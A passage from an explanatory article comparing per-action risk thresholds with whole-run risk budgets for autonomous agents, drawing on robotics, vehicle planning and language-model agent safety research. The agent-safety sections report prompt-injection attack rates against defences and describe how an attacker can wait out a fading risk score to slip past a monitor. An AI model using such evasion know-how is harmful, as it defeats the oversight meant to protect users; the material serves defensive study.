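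Whether ProSh's answer is better depends on what the cost represents. If it is money or fuel and the agent repeats the task many times, an average of 0.5 may be all that matters. If a cost of 1 means an unrecoverable failure, a limit of 0.5 allows half of all runs to fail this way, and an owner who finds that unacceptable would need a much lower limit.

Requiring every run to stay within the limit is too strict for rare failures, though. With a limit of 0.1, the deletion agent would have to archive everything, as it would under a logical shield. Designers can avoid this by counting each deletion's probability of failure against the limit, whether or not the deletion fails. The agent can then make deletions in every run until those probabilities add up to 0.1.

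Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that ProSh's expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most 2Δ / (1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for costs. Their experiments use γ = 0.995, so the excess could be as much as 400 times that error. Their proof that ProSh can come close to the best permitted reward covers only deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible outcome.

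The experiments compared ProSh with five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, using three random seeds for each. Two tasks penalised the robot for moving too fast, and the other four for leaving a permitted area or touching hazards. The cost limit was 10 in four tasks and 5 in the remaining two.

ProSh stayed under the limit throughout both speed tasks, and after the first few steps in the two tasks that involved driving in circles. It was less reliable in the two tasks that required reaching a goal among hazards, where it averaged about the limit and exceeded it in some runs. The version of Sauté RL in the comparison was safe in nearly every task and earned the highest reward in one of the speed tasks, but it earned almost nothing in the two goal tasks. These results support ProSh as a compromise between safety and reward. However, a robot can exceed a speed limit many times in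 one run and carry on, so the tests are weaker evidence about failures that must not happen even once.

### A budget with a fallback plan

Huang and colleagues designed their planner for vehicles that must keep replanning as traffic changes. At each step, it plans a short distance ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. This is called receding-horizon control. The budget starts at ρ₀, and the planner adds a small amount δ after every step. It subtracts two risks for each action it takes:

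- the chance of a collision during the next step
- the chance of a collision if the vehicle then has to brake to a complete stop

Because the planner includes the second risk, it has always reserved enough of the budget for an emergency stop before it might need one. If no new plan fits the budget, the vehicle brakes and waits until one does. Huang and colleagues prove that the probability of a collision within T steps is at most ρ₀ + δT, so with any top-up, the permitted total grows with the length of the run. The proof assumes that traffic predictions are correct and that a plan exists when the vehicle starts. It also counts a stationary vehicle as safe, so being hit while stopped is not a violation.

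In the first simulation, the vehicle had to get past another one turning left at a T-junction. The collision limit was 1% with no top-up, and each planner completed 1,000 trials:

| Planner | Collisions | Average driving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never replans | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replans with the full limit each time | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans using optimistic predictions | 1.5% | 23.87 |
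| Tracks the remaining budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The budget planner used the whole permitted risk and had the lowest cost of the three planners that stayed within the limit. It had 10 collisions and the optimistic planner had 15, but that difference could be chance. Restoring the full limit at every step did no harm here, unlike on the racetrack, because the junction involved only one dangerous moment and the planner's predictions were very cautious.

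The second simulation added another vehicle and lowered the limit to one in a million, which the researchers equate to about one collision per year of operation. The budget planner's driving cost was 9.6% lower than that of the planner that restored the full limit. None of the planners had a collision in 1,000 trials, far too few to test such a low limit.

Finally, they installed the planner on a real autonomous truck, which had to turn into an aisle while avoiding a simulated oncoming truck. This was the only test with a top-up. The budget started at one in 100,000 and grew by one in a million at each step. The planner updated its plan 20 times a second and stayed within its budget. When the simulated truck turned across the real truck's path, the planner used most of the budget at the turning point.

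## Does making each action safe make a long run safe?

With 100 requests, the 1% threshold and the 10% budget gave almost the same result, 80 deletions and 81. Suppose the deletion agent now receives 1,000 requests in the same proportions, 800 routine and 200 doubtful, and the owner still accepts a 10% chance of failure over the whole run. The threshold permits all 800 routine deletions, because each has a risk of only 0.1%. The chance that at least one of them destroys a needed file is

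1 − 0.999^800 ≈ 55.1%

A planner with a fixed 10% risk budget stops deleting far sooner. It can make 100 routine deletions if it adds up the risks using Boole's inequality, or 105, for a whole-run risk of 9.97%, if it multiplies the probabilities of success. In both cases it archives about nine files out of ten.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because it would block either none of the routine deletions or all of them. For all 800 to fit within the budget, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.013%, roughly an eighth of the present figure. Better backups or better checks on the files might reduce the risk that far.

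The owner might still prefer 800 deletions at 55% to 100 at 10%, but a threshold takes that choice out of the owner's hands.

### Runs without an end

Some agents have no last request. For these, the useful quantity is the hazard, which is the probability that the next step causes a failure, given everything that has happened so far and no failure yet. If the hazard never falls below some fixed h greater than zero, then

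P(no failure in n steps) ≤ (1 − h)ⁿ

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows, so failure is eventually certain. If each routine deletion carries a 0.1% risk, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after 693 deletions and 99% after about 4,600. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Does Not Compose* that this argument holds even if the steps aren't independent, because each hazard is already conditional on the history.

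Engineers who design controllers for endless tasks usually limit the risk of each step. According to Schmid and colleagues, they do this because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so no controller could meet a limit on the risk of the whole run. A limit on each step makes sense for temporary harm. If a heating system lets a room get too cold in 1% of hours, the owner can live with that for decades. If the failure is permanent, a 1% limit on each step affects how soon it is likely to happen but doesn't keep its total probability low.

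*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* shows that an endless run can still have a small total risk if the risk at each step shrinks fast enough. Its example is a system that settles towards a safe resting point, with its average squared distance from that point shrinking by a constant factor at each step. The probability of leaving the safe region at each step then has an upper bound that shrinks by the same factor. If that bound starts at 4% and halves at every step, the total risk is at most 4% / (1 − 0.5) = 8%, however long the system runs. This holds even for random disturbances with no maximum size, as long as they weaken as the system settles.

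A hazard that falls towards zero can still fall too slowly. Suppose step t has a risk of 1% divided by t. The hundredth step then has a risk of only 0.01%, but the sum of the risks passes 10% after about 12,400 steps and grows without limit, so eventual failure is again certain. Neither pattern applies to a deletion agent, because its thousandth routine deletion is as dangerous as its first.

Checking one step at a time can still protect a longer stretch if each check considers the probability of staying safe over that stretch. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, estimate the probability that a system will stay safe for the next 10 units of time. Their controller permits only actions that keep this probability, on average, from falling below 90%. They simulated a system that had to stay above a boundary despite random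 disturbances, and made every controller take the riskiest actions its own rule allowed. Their controller kept the probability close to 90%, while three others that considered only the next moment could not keep it high, mainly because small risks accumulated. But the 10-unit window moves forward with the system, so the 90% figure applies to each window and not to an endless run.

### Keeping the total finite

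The simplest way to bound total risk is to fix the length of the run. The budget then covers a set number of requests, after which the agent stops or archives everything. This only works if people respect the end of the run, because restarting the agent with a fresh 10% whenever the budget runs out removes the limit on total risk.

A designer who doesn't know how long the run will last can use a shrinking allowance. If the whole budget is Δ, step t may use up to Δ/2ᵗ. The allowances are a half of Δ, then a quarter, an eighth and so on, so they never add up to more than Δ. Halving the allowance with every request soon rules out even routine deletions. With Δ = 10%, the sixth request has an allowance of 0.156%, which is enough for a routine deletion, but the seventh has only 0.078%, which isn't. Halving it with every batch of 100 requests is less restrictive. The agent can then make 50 routine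 deletions in the first batch, followed by 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1, and none after that.

Slower schedules would spread these deletions out without adding many more. As long as each deletion carries a 0.1% risk, a 10% budget allows about 100 of them, whether they happen over a week or a century. A shrinking allowance suits agents whose actions become safer with time, such as a system that is still learning which files people need.

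The remaining option is a budget that renews, for example every month or every 100 requests. The agent can then keep working, but the total risk keeps growing. If each period uses its full 10%, the risk after ten periods is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65.1%

The limits compare as follows over the 1,000 requests, if they arrive in ten batches with 80 routine and 20 doubtful files in each:

| Limit | Deletions | Whole-run risk |
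|---|---|---|
| 1% threshold on each action | 800 | 55.1% |
| 10% budget, renewed for each batch | 810 | 63.3% |
| 10% budget for the whole run, summed risks | 100 | 9.5% |
| 10% budget for the whole run, exact risks | 105 | 9.97% |
| 10% budget, halved with each batch | 97 | 9.2% |

The renewed budget is slightly riskier than the threshold because it also allows one doubtful deletion in each batch. To keep the overall risk of ten renewals within 10%, the owner would have to cut each budget to about 1.05%, which brings the total back to 100 deletions.

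Renewing the risk budget is reasonable when the owner cares about the rate of failure. A company that runs a service for decades may accept one serious loss every ten years on average, if it can survive each one. Renewal is much harder to defend when a single failure would end the company.

Discounting also renews the budget, though less obviously. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2018) limits a sum in which the risk of each later step counts for less. This keeps an endless problem solvable even if disturbances have no maximum size, because risks far in the future barely count. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, an endless series of routine deletions, each with a 0.1% risk, has a discounted risk of 0.1% / (1 − 0.99) = 10%, which is exactly the owner's budget. The constraint would therefore let the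 agent delete routine files forever, although it would almost certainly destroy a needed one within a few thousand deletions.

### Failures that share a cause

The figure of 55.1% assumes that the failures are independent. With the same individual risks, the chance of at least one failure in a run could be anywhere from 0.1% to 80%, depending on how much the failures overlap. The expected number of failures is 0.8 in every case, so when failures tend to happen together (positive dependence), fewer runs have any failures, but those that do have more of them on average.

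Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, explains why this differs from the usual engineering advice about shared causes. An engineer who installs two pumps so that one can replace the other wants them to fail at different times, because the system fails only if both do. In a chain of steps where any single failure ruins the result, overlapping failures waste less of the budget. For two steps, the exact rule is

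P(A or B fails) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(both fail)

If each of two steps has a 5% risk of failure, the risks sum to 10%. The actual chance that at least one fails is 9.75% if the steps are independent and about 8.3% if their failures have a correlation of 0.3.

Li measured that average correlation in a two-step security system, in which language models first classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack. Cases that were hard at one step tended to be hard at the other. A large enough audit that recorded both steps together gave a risk bound 13.7% tighter than the simple sum, but a smaller audit gave a bound worse than the sum. Li also proves that for three or more steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair can make the estimate too low. A designer who lacks a large joint audit should therefore keep using the sum.

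Hidden differences between runs are another form of positive dependence. Suppose half of all servers have perfect backups, so deletions there can't cause a failure, and a routine deletion on the other half has a 0.2% risk. The average risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of a failure in 800 deletions falls to 39.9%. The hazard also seems to decline over time, because servers with backups make up a growing share of those that have had no failure, but each deletion on a server without backups still has a 0.2% risk.

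Researchers face the same ambiguity when they measure how often AI agents fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success curves alone can't establish this, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant or even a rising hazard, can produce the same curve. Running the same task several times gives more information. This work concerns ordinary task failure, which an agent can often repair, but it gives good reason not to assume that an agent becomes safer just because its average failure rate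 seems to fall.

### How risk grows in language-model agents

In direct measurements of unsafe behaviour, risk grows with the length of a run, but more slowly than it would if steps were independent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 test scenarios with limits of 4 and 10 turns between an attacker and an agent. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If each turn had carried the same independent risk, it would have risen to about 76%, but some runs ended before reaching the limit, and the scenarios probably differed a lot in difficulty. The increase was largest for failures that built up over several steps.

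Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents that repeatedly looked for new work and carried it out. With ordinary safeguards, attacks had succeeded in 2.9% of runs after 5 rounds and 6.2% after 10, but still only 6.2% after 20. A fixed safeguard that blocks an attack once will often block it every time, so repeating the attack adds little risk. Multiplying a per-step risk over a long run can therefore overstate the total risk.

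A per-step figure can also be far too low if it ignores earlier steps, as with the household robot and the stove. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studied this in office and technical tasks, where an agent can leak confidential data by reading a file, summarising it and emailing the summary outside the company. The researchers recorded 357 runs by an agent based on Claude Sonnet and tracked the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. They used these to estimate the probability of a violation within the next few steps.

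On 72 test runs, a monitor based on this record detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs. Showing it the last three actions raised detection only to 57.9%. The comparison favours the monitor somewhat, because the rules for tracking the agent's state were similar to the rules for labelling runs as violations. The rules also didn't cover the content of emails, so they may have counted some harmless messages as leaks.

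### One budget across an agent's steps

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give a language-model agent a single budget for its whole task. Their system, TAS, starts with a budget B of 20 cost units and subtracts the cost of each step. If the steps so far have cost Cₜ, the remaining budget is Bₜ = B − Cₜ. Before each new step, TAS does the following:

1. It samples 200 possible outputs for the action the agent has proposed and gives each one a cost.
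2. It averages roughly the worst 5% of these costs, giving the highest ones more weight. This average is the estimated tail risk M.
3. If M is below Bₜ, the agent takes the step. If M equals Bₜ, the agent takes the step and then stops.
4. If M is above Bₜ, TAS rejects the action, returns to the state before it and asks for another. After about three failed retries, it gives a safe standard reply and ends the task.

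Each action's cost combines hand-written rules with a risk score from another language model. The rules assign a base cost, from 0.5 for a low-risk action to 12 for a critical one. They multiply this by 0.8 if the action only reads data and by 2.2 if it is irreversible, and they add more for private data or outside recipients. By these rules alone, a high-risk irreversible action has a cost of at least 13.2, so the budget allows one such action but not two.

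Pan and colleagues tested TAS on three collections of simulated tasks. On Agent Security Bench, they averaged the results over four language models. TAS reduced the success rate of attacks placed in the user's prompt from 76.9% to 45.2%. For attacks hidden in the data the agent reads, the rate fell from 48.6% to 29.7%. Performance without attacks stayed about the same, at 63.6% compared with 61.8%. On Agent-SafetyBench, the average safety score was 0.66 with TAS, 0.60 with the best competing defence and 0.40 with none.

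The third collection, AgentDojo, gives the clearest view of the trade-off between safety and useful work. The competitors mostly check steps or tool calls separately. Progent restricts which tools the agent may use, DRIFT isolates injected instructions, and Firewall filters what goes into and comes out of each tool. Sentinel intercepts sensitive operations, while GuardAgent uses a second agent to check the first. The results for two of the models were:

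| Defence | GPT-4o: attack success | GPT-4o: utility | GPT-5.2: attack success | GPT-5.2: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 56.7% | 6.8% | 76.9% |
| Progent | 46.5% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 76.9% |
| DRIFT | 15.8% | 30.6% | 5.1% | 41.5% |
| Firewall | 12.7% | 52.8% | 4.9% | 64.3% |
| Sentinel | 5.0% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 14.6% |
| GuardAgent | 5.0% | 34.9% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| TAS | 3.9% | 63.3% | 1.4% | 76.4% |

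TAS was about as safe as GuardAgent with GPT-5.2, but it preserved far more of the agent's usefulness. It needed 2.34 times as much computation as an agent with no defence, mostly because of the sampling.

These results are encouraging for shared budgets, but they don't isolate the effect of sharing. When Pan and colleagues removed the budget, attacks on GPT-5.2 through the user's prompt succeeded 81.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the full system and 69.8% with no defence at all. Removing the budget seems to have removed the limit entirely. A more informative test would keep the same risk estimates and replace the shared budget with a fixed threshold on each step. The closest result comes from removing the model of how risk carries over between steps, which raised the success rate of the same attacks from 48.4% to 53.8% on GPT-5.2 and from 48.4% to 70.0% on Qwen2-72B.

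The budget of 20 also doesn't correspond to any probability of failure. By the hand-written rules alone, a simple read scores 0.4, so fifty harmless reads would use up the budget. TAS may therefore act partly as a step limit in long tasks. The sampling is also poorly suited to very rare failures. If a harmful output has a probability of 0.1%, a sample of 200 will miss it about 82% of the time.

### Risk that fades between rounds

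A shared budget is useful only if it lasts as long as the risk does. Wu and colleagues observe that most safeguards for language-model agents reset with every task, while the agent's notes and unfinished work carry over. If a safeguard has an independent 5% chance of failing in each round, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 50% after fourteen rounds.

Letting old evidence fade gradually doesn't solve the problem, because a patient attacker can always wait until the risk score falls below the blocking threshold. In one test, a suspicious event raised the score to 0.8, and the system blocked sensitive actions while the score was at least 0.5. The score fell by 30% in each quiet round, to 0.56 after one and 0.39 after two. An attacker who waited one round never succeeded, but one who waited two rounds succeeded 97% of the time. The necessary wait doesn't depend on how long the agent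 runs. When the system kept the score at 0.8 permanently, no attack succeeded at any waiting time tested.

If the score never fades, an attacker can disrupt the agent just by setting off the alarm on purpose. In a test of this attack, the agent never finished all its work. Wu and colleagues suggest that an authorised person should be able to clear the score, instead of having it fade with time.

Their score measures evidence of an attack. An authorised deletion adds nothing to it, so the score would not stop the deletion agent from making all 800 routine deletions. The argument against fading still applies to a budget for accidents. If spent risk fades by 1% with every request, the agent can go on making routine deletions forever, just as it could under a discounted sum.

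### When a limit on each action is enough

One defense of per-action limits is that many agents do short jobs. If an agent takes at most n risky actions in a job and each has a risk of at most τ, the risk for the whole job is at most n × τ. A designer can enforce this bound with just a threshold on each action's risk and a counter for risky actions. For example, limits of 0.1% per action and 20 risky actions per job keep the job's risk to at most 2%.

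In some kinds of work, little risk also seems to carry over from one step to the next. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's tests, the estimated chance of a violation within five steps stayed below 5% for system administration and fixing code, whatever the agent had done before. For research and communication tasks, it was 85% once the agent had reached even mild risk. A company could reasonably use simple limits for system administration and fixing code, and track the whole run for research and communication.

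The risk from short jobs still adds up if the same agent does many of them. About 4% of the system administration runs ended in a violation. At that rate, twenty independent runs would have a 56% chance of at least one violation. Close supervision can keep the risk from adding up if a person can undo the damage, for example by restoring deleted files from a copy that the storage system keeps for 30 days. A weekly review of the agent's logs would not help if the files were already gone.

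Per-action limits are also harder to sabotage than a shared budget, which the system has to store, protect and update correctly. A fixed threshold can't run out, but an attacker who can make the agent waste a shared budget can stop the agent from working.

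## How much does caution cost, and when is no plan allowed?

Any limit on the risk of a whole run prevents some useful work. In the example with 1,000 requests, a 10% budget left about 900 files in the archive. Critics of explicit budgets also object that planners waste part of the risk they are allowed, because most planners replace the true constraint with a stricter one that is easier to compute. Geng and Xie call a solution conservative if its probability of failure is far below the limit, or if its objective value is far from optimal. The first can happen without the second. The Mars landing plan used less than a sixth of its risk budget, but its driving distance was within 0.67 metres of optimal.

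A planner can lose value in three ways. Boole's inequality may overstate a plan's risk, a convex approximation may require too much margin, and if the planner has only a few distinct plans, none may use the full risk budget.

### Measured gaps in path planning

Ono and colleagues measured how much risk their planner left unused in a simulated path-planning task. A vehicle had 50 steps to cross a grid of 100 by 100 cells with five rectangular obstacles, while random disturbances pushed it off course. They computed a policy for each of three risk limits and simulated each policy 10,000 times:

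| Risk limit | Measured failure rate | Planned risk (sum over steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

The planned risk differs from the limit because of jumps between plans and the tolerance of the search for λ. This gap was 1.30 percentage points with the 10% limit and 0.05 with the 1% limit. The measured failure rate differs from the planned risk because of Boole's inequality. This gap was 0.65 percentage points with the 10% limit and 0.14 with the 1% limit, but the 0.14 could be chance because the measured rate there rests on only about six failures.

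These results support explicit budgets. Every policy stayed within its limit, and at the two looser limits the vehicle used about 80% of the risk it was allowed. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.01% lengthened the average planned path by only about 6%, from 82.6 to 87.2 cells over 100 random maps. The experiment did not include an exact planner, so it didn't measure how much shorter the best possible paths would have been.

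### Why the sum works better for tight limits

Suppose a planner takes many small, independent risks and stops when they add up to Δ. The true whole-run risk is then about 1 − e^(−Δ):

| Sum of the risks | True risk | Unused risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 33.0% | 7.0 |
| 90% | 59.3% | 30.7 |

When the risk budget Δ is small, the unused part is about Δ²/2, so a budget ten times smaller leaves about a hundred times less unused. The unused part arises because Boole's inequality counts runs with two or more failures more than once, and such runs are very rare when the total risk is small. Ono and colleagues use this argument to defend the inequality, since most missions set low risk limits.

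Their gap at the 1% limit was much larger than 0.005 points, probably because the failures were not independent. A vehicle that drifts into an obstacle may still be inside it at the next step, and the sum counts both steps. The sum equals the probability of failure times the average number of failed steps in a failed run. For the 1% policy, this average was about 0.95 / 0.81 ≈ 1.17.

Irreversible failures can make that average far larger, because the run may stay in a failure state until it ends. Suppose the deletion agent's designer counts a failure at every step where a needed file is missing. The 0.1% risk from a routine deletion at the first of 100 requests then counts 100 times, which uses the whole 10% budget. Even if the agent saved its deletions for the last requests, it could make only 13, at a true risk of 1.3%. If the designer instead counted each deletion's risk once, when the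 agent deletes the file, the agent could make 81 deletions.

A planner loses more if it also gives every step the same limit. For a mission of N steps that must succeed with probability S, Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, show that this approach requires each step to be safe with probability at least

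1 − (1 − S) / N

An agent that must be 90% safe over 1,000 steps can take a risk of only 0.01% per step if it divides its risk budget evenly. Under that limit, the deletion agent would have to archive everything. If it divided the same budget unevenly, it could make 100 routine deletions.

Marques Barbosa and Löfberg recalculate the division of the risk budget each time their vehicle replans, and they add a penalty on allocated risk to the planner's objective. In their simulation, raising a low penalty tenfold produced longer, more cautious paths. A designer can therefore choose to leave part of the budget unused by raising the penalty.

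### Counting only the first failure

A run can contain many failures but only one first failure. The events "the first failure happens at step 1", "the first failure happens at step 2" and so on never overlap, so their probabilities add up exactly:

P(at least one failure) = sum over k of P(the first failure happens at step k)

In the deletion agent's plan, the 80 routine deletions contribute 7.69% to the risk. The doubtful deletion can cause the first failure only if all the others succeed, so it contributes 0.999^80 × 2% ≈ 1.85%. The true risk is the sum, 9.54%.

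Ordinary dynamic programming cannot use this sum directly, because the current state may not show whether the run has already failed. The binary variable from the first section records this. Schmid and colleagues use it to give a reward of λ, the amount their search adjusts, at the end of each run that had no failure.

*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) gives an earlier exact method that adds a whole function to the state instead of one bit, which makes the problem much harder to compute. One bit at most doubles the number of states. After a failure, the best policy is the one that minimizes the cost function, whatever the value of λ, so the one-bit method computes that policy only once. As a result, it tended to be slightly faster than the version based on Boole's inequality.

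Schmid and colleagues compared the two on a simulated vehicle that chooses one of eight directions at each step. Its cost falls as it gets closer to the centre of the map, but the centre is unsafe:

| Required safety | Cost with Boole's inequality | Cost with the exact method |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5,822 | 4,122 |
| 10% | 4,113 | 1,522 |

With a 60% safety requirement, the Boole method costs 41% more. Few owners would accept the 90% chance of failure in the second row, but that row helps show where the loss comes from. Keeping the Boole planning method but measuring each policy's true risk cut the cost from 4,113 to 3,330. Planning with the exact method cut it by a further 1,808. A designer who can't replace a Boole planner can still recover some of the loss by measuring the true risk of its policies and adjusting λ to match.

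The difference was much smaller in another test, where the unsafe area was in a different place and both methods reached a true safety of 90%. The exact policy's average cost was 7,260, and the Boole policy's was 7,580.

### A fishery that cannot recover

The second problem in the same paper involves a truly irreversible failure. A government sets the fishing effort at each of 100 steps to maximize the total catch. If the stock falls below 13 units, it almost never recovers, even if all fishing stops. The probability that the stock stays above that level throughout must be at least 75%.

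The Boole method finds no feasible plan. A stock that collapses at step 40 stays below the level at nearly every later step, so the sum counts one collapse about 60 times. If every collapse counted 60 times, a limit of 25% on the sum would allow a true risk of only about 0.4%. The exact method finds a plan that meets the requirement and catches 130.13 units.

To compare the two methods at the same level of risk, Schmid and colleagues adjusted the Boole method's penalty until its true safety reached 75%. It then caught 121.69 units, about 6% less than the exact method. The exact policy fished harder early on, while the Boole policy took its risks late in the run, when a collapse would incur fewer penalties. Some of the exact method's advantage comes from deliberately catching whatever remains when a collapse is likely.

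Repeated counting can even make a planner choose the more dangerous of two plans. Schmid and colleagues describe a three-step example in which one plan has a 10% chance of a lasting failure at the first step, and the other has a 20% chance of failing at the last step. Adding up the probability of being in a failed state at each step gives 0.3 for the first plan and 0.2 for the second. If the plans are otherwise equal, the planner chooses the second however large the penalty is, although that plan is twice as likely to fail.

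This is strong evidence against adding up the time spent in failure when failures are permanent, but much weaker evidence against risk budgets in general, since one extra bit fixes the problem. The exact method becomes slow for large problems because it must calculate values for a grid of states. Boole's inequality is still useful for those problems, provided the designer counts each failure only once.

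### Convex approximations

Planners often choose continuous quantities, such as a vehicle's distance from an obstacle. The plans that satisfy a chance constraint may then form a non-convex set, where a plan halfway between two allowed plans can be forbidden. Geng and Xie report that the general problem is strongly NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a fixed factor of the optimum.

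Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, replace the difficult constraint with a stricter convex one. Let F be the amount by which a plan crosses a safety boundary, so that F is positive when the plan fails. The probability of failure is the average of a step function that equals 1 when F is positive and 0 otherwise. They replace the step with a convex function ψ that is never below it, which gives

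P(F > 0) ≤ E[ψ(F / t)] for any t > 0

Any plan that keeps the right-hand side at or below α also keeps the probability of failure at or below α. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that the least wasteful choice is ψ(z) = max(1 + z, 0). With the best value of t, the constraint becomes

CVaR₁₋α(F) ≤ 0

where CVaR is the conditional value-at-risk. With α = 5%, the original constraint lets the worst 5% of cases cross the boundary by any distance. The new one requires those cases to stay on the safe side on average. A plan that meets it is always safe enough, but a cheaper plan may exist.

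The vehicle whose position has a Gaussian error of 10 metres shows the size of the loss. With a 5% limit on crossing a boundary, it needs these margins:

| Constraint | Required margin | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 16.4 m | 5.0% |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 20.6 m | 2.0% |
| Exponential function, ψ(z) = e^z | 24.5 m | 0.7% |

This simple case needs no approximation because the exact margin has a formula. With more complicated uncertainty, even conditional value-at-risk can be hard to compute. The exponential version is more conservative but often easier to compute, because independent random variables contribute separate factors. Nemirovski and Shapiro call it the Bernstein approximation.

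Another option is to draw random scenarios and require the plan to work in all of them. This needs few assumptions about the probabilities, but the number of scenarios grows as the limit tightens. In one of Nemirovski and Shapiro's examples, a problem with 200 decision variables and a 1% limit needs 285,063 scenarios for 99% confidence that the plan meets the limit. The Bernstein approximation stays practical for very rare failures because its size does not depend on the limit. An owner with a very tight limit may reasonably accept wider margins to get a plan that a computer can find.

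Conditional value-at-risk is a poor substitute when failure is all-or-nothing. If F is 1 when the deletion agent destroys a needed file and 0 otherwise, the average of the worst 10% of runs can be zero only if no run fails. The agent would have to archive everything, even though its budget allows 10% of runs to fail. Conditional value-at-risk works better with distances and battery levels because they measure how close a safe run came to failure.

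### Jumps between plans

The third kind of loss occurs even when the planner calculates risk exactly. The deletion agent can make 81 deletions at a risk of 9.5% or 82 at 11.3%, but no fixed plan has a risk of exactly 10%.

Choosing randomly between two fixed policies can fill the gap. Schmid and colleagues use this method and prove that two policies are enough to reach the best result under a joint chance constraint. For the deletion agent, the best mixture makes only the 80 routine deletions with probability 92.5% and deletes all 100 files with probability 7.5%. Its risk over the whole run is exactly 10%, and it makes 81.5 deletions on average.

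The mixture therefore makes only half a deletion more on average than the fixed plan, but about one run in 13 has a 38.4% chance of destroying a needed file. An owner who plans to run the agent only once has good reason to prefer the fixed plan, even though it leaves some of the risk budget unused.

A strict risk budget can lose much more value when a task offers only a few very different plans. If the only choices are a safe plan worth 10 units and a plan worth 100 whose risk is just above the limit, the budget loses 90 units. The planner should report such cases, because the owner might accept a slightly higher limit after seeing how much value it would add.

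### Checking whether any plan exists

Before it looks for the best plan, the algorithm of Ono and colleagues checks whether the lowest achievable sum of risks is within the limit. Schmid and colleagues do the same with the exact risk. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of staying safe from step k to the end, starting in state s. At the last step, V is 1 in a safe state and 0 in a failure state. The planner then works backward:

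V_k(s) = maximum over a of E[V_{k+1}(s′)] if s is safe, and 0 if s is a failure state

The lowest achievable whole-run risk is 1 − V₀(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If it exceeds the limit, no policy qualifies.

Take the nearly full archive, where archiving a file carries a 1.5% risk. For the usual 100 requests, the safest plan is to delete the routine files and archive the doubtful ones. Its risk is

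1 − 0.999^80 × 0.985^20 ≈ 31.8%

So no plan can meet a 10% limit. Before the agent touches a file, the owner can add storage, accept fewer requests or raise the limit.

A check that uses Boole's inequality can wrongly report that no plan exists. Here the separate risks add up to 38%, so the check would reject a limit of 35% even though the safest plan meets it. The same error, on a larger scale, left the fishery without a plan. A planner should therefore repeat the check with the exact recursion whenever it can before telling the owner that a task is impossible.

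### When a later replan has no solution

An agent can start with an acceptable plan and later have none. This matters in model predictive control (also called receding-horizon control) because the controller makes a new plan after every action. A controller is recursively feasible if having an acceptable plan at one step guarantees that it will have one at every later step.

Suppose a mission must succeed with probability 95%. The first action is safe in itself and leads to a good position with probability 90%, from which the mission succeeds 99% of the time. Otherwise it leads to a bad position with a 60% chance of success. The plan qualifies, because its overall probability of success is

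0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 95.1%

If the vehicle reaches the bad position, a controller that again requires a 95% probability of success will find no plan. The original plan was still sound, because it allowed for this outcome. Wang and Gros (2021) show that the remaining probability of success can fall in a particular run but stays at or above the required level on average.

They turn this into a rule for replanning. At each step, the controller calculates how safe the old plan would be from the current state, and the new plan must keep at least a fraction γ of that safety. The old plan always passes this test, so the controller can never run out of options. If the first plan has safety S₀, the safety of the whole mission is at least

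S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_{N−1}

For example, a controller that starts with a 97% plan and replans 19 times can guarantee 95% overall by setting every γ to about 0.9989. In the bad position above, it would require about 59.9% safety instead of an impossible 95%. It would then continue with the mission, though a system with a safe stopping point might do better to stop there.

Wang and Gros prove this for plans that extend to the end of the mission and leave shorter planning windows for later work. The rule also assumes that the controller can calculate the old plan's remaining safety correctly.

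Other remedies keep a safe option in reserve. The truck planner described earlier reserves enough of its risk budget for an emergency stop, and the lunar rover has a separate policy for reaching safety after a fault. These remedies work well if the reserve option is safe. For the deletion agent, archiving is a good fallback only while the archive has room.

A controller can also relax the constraint when it finds no plan. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) requires the relaxation to be as small as possible and to have certain probabilistic properties. In simulations, this approach solved problems that controllers with fixed sequences of actions could not, and it outperformed them on problems both could solve. The controller always has an action available, but an owner with a strict risk budget would still need a bound on the total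 risk that repeated relaxations can add.

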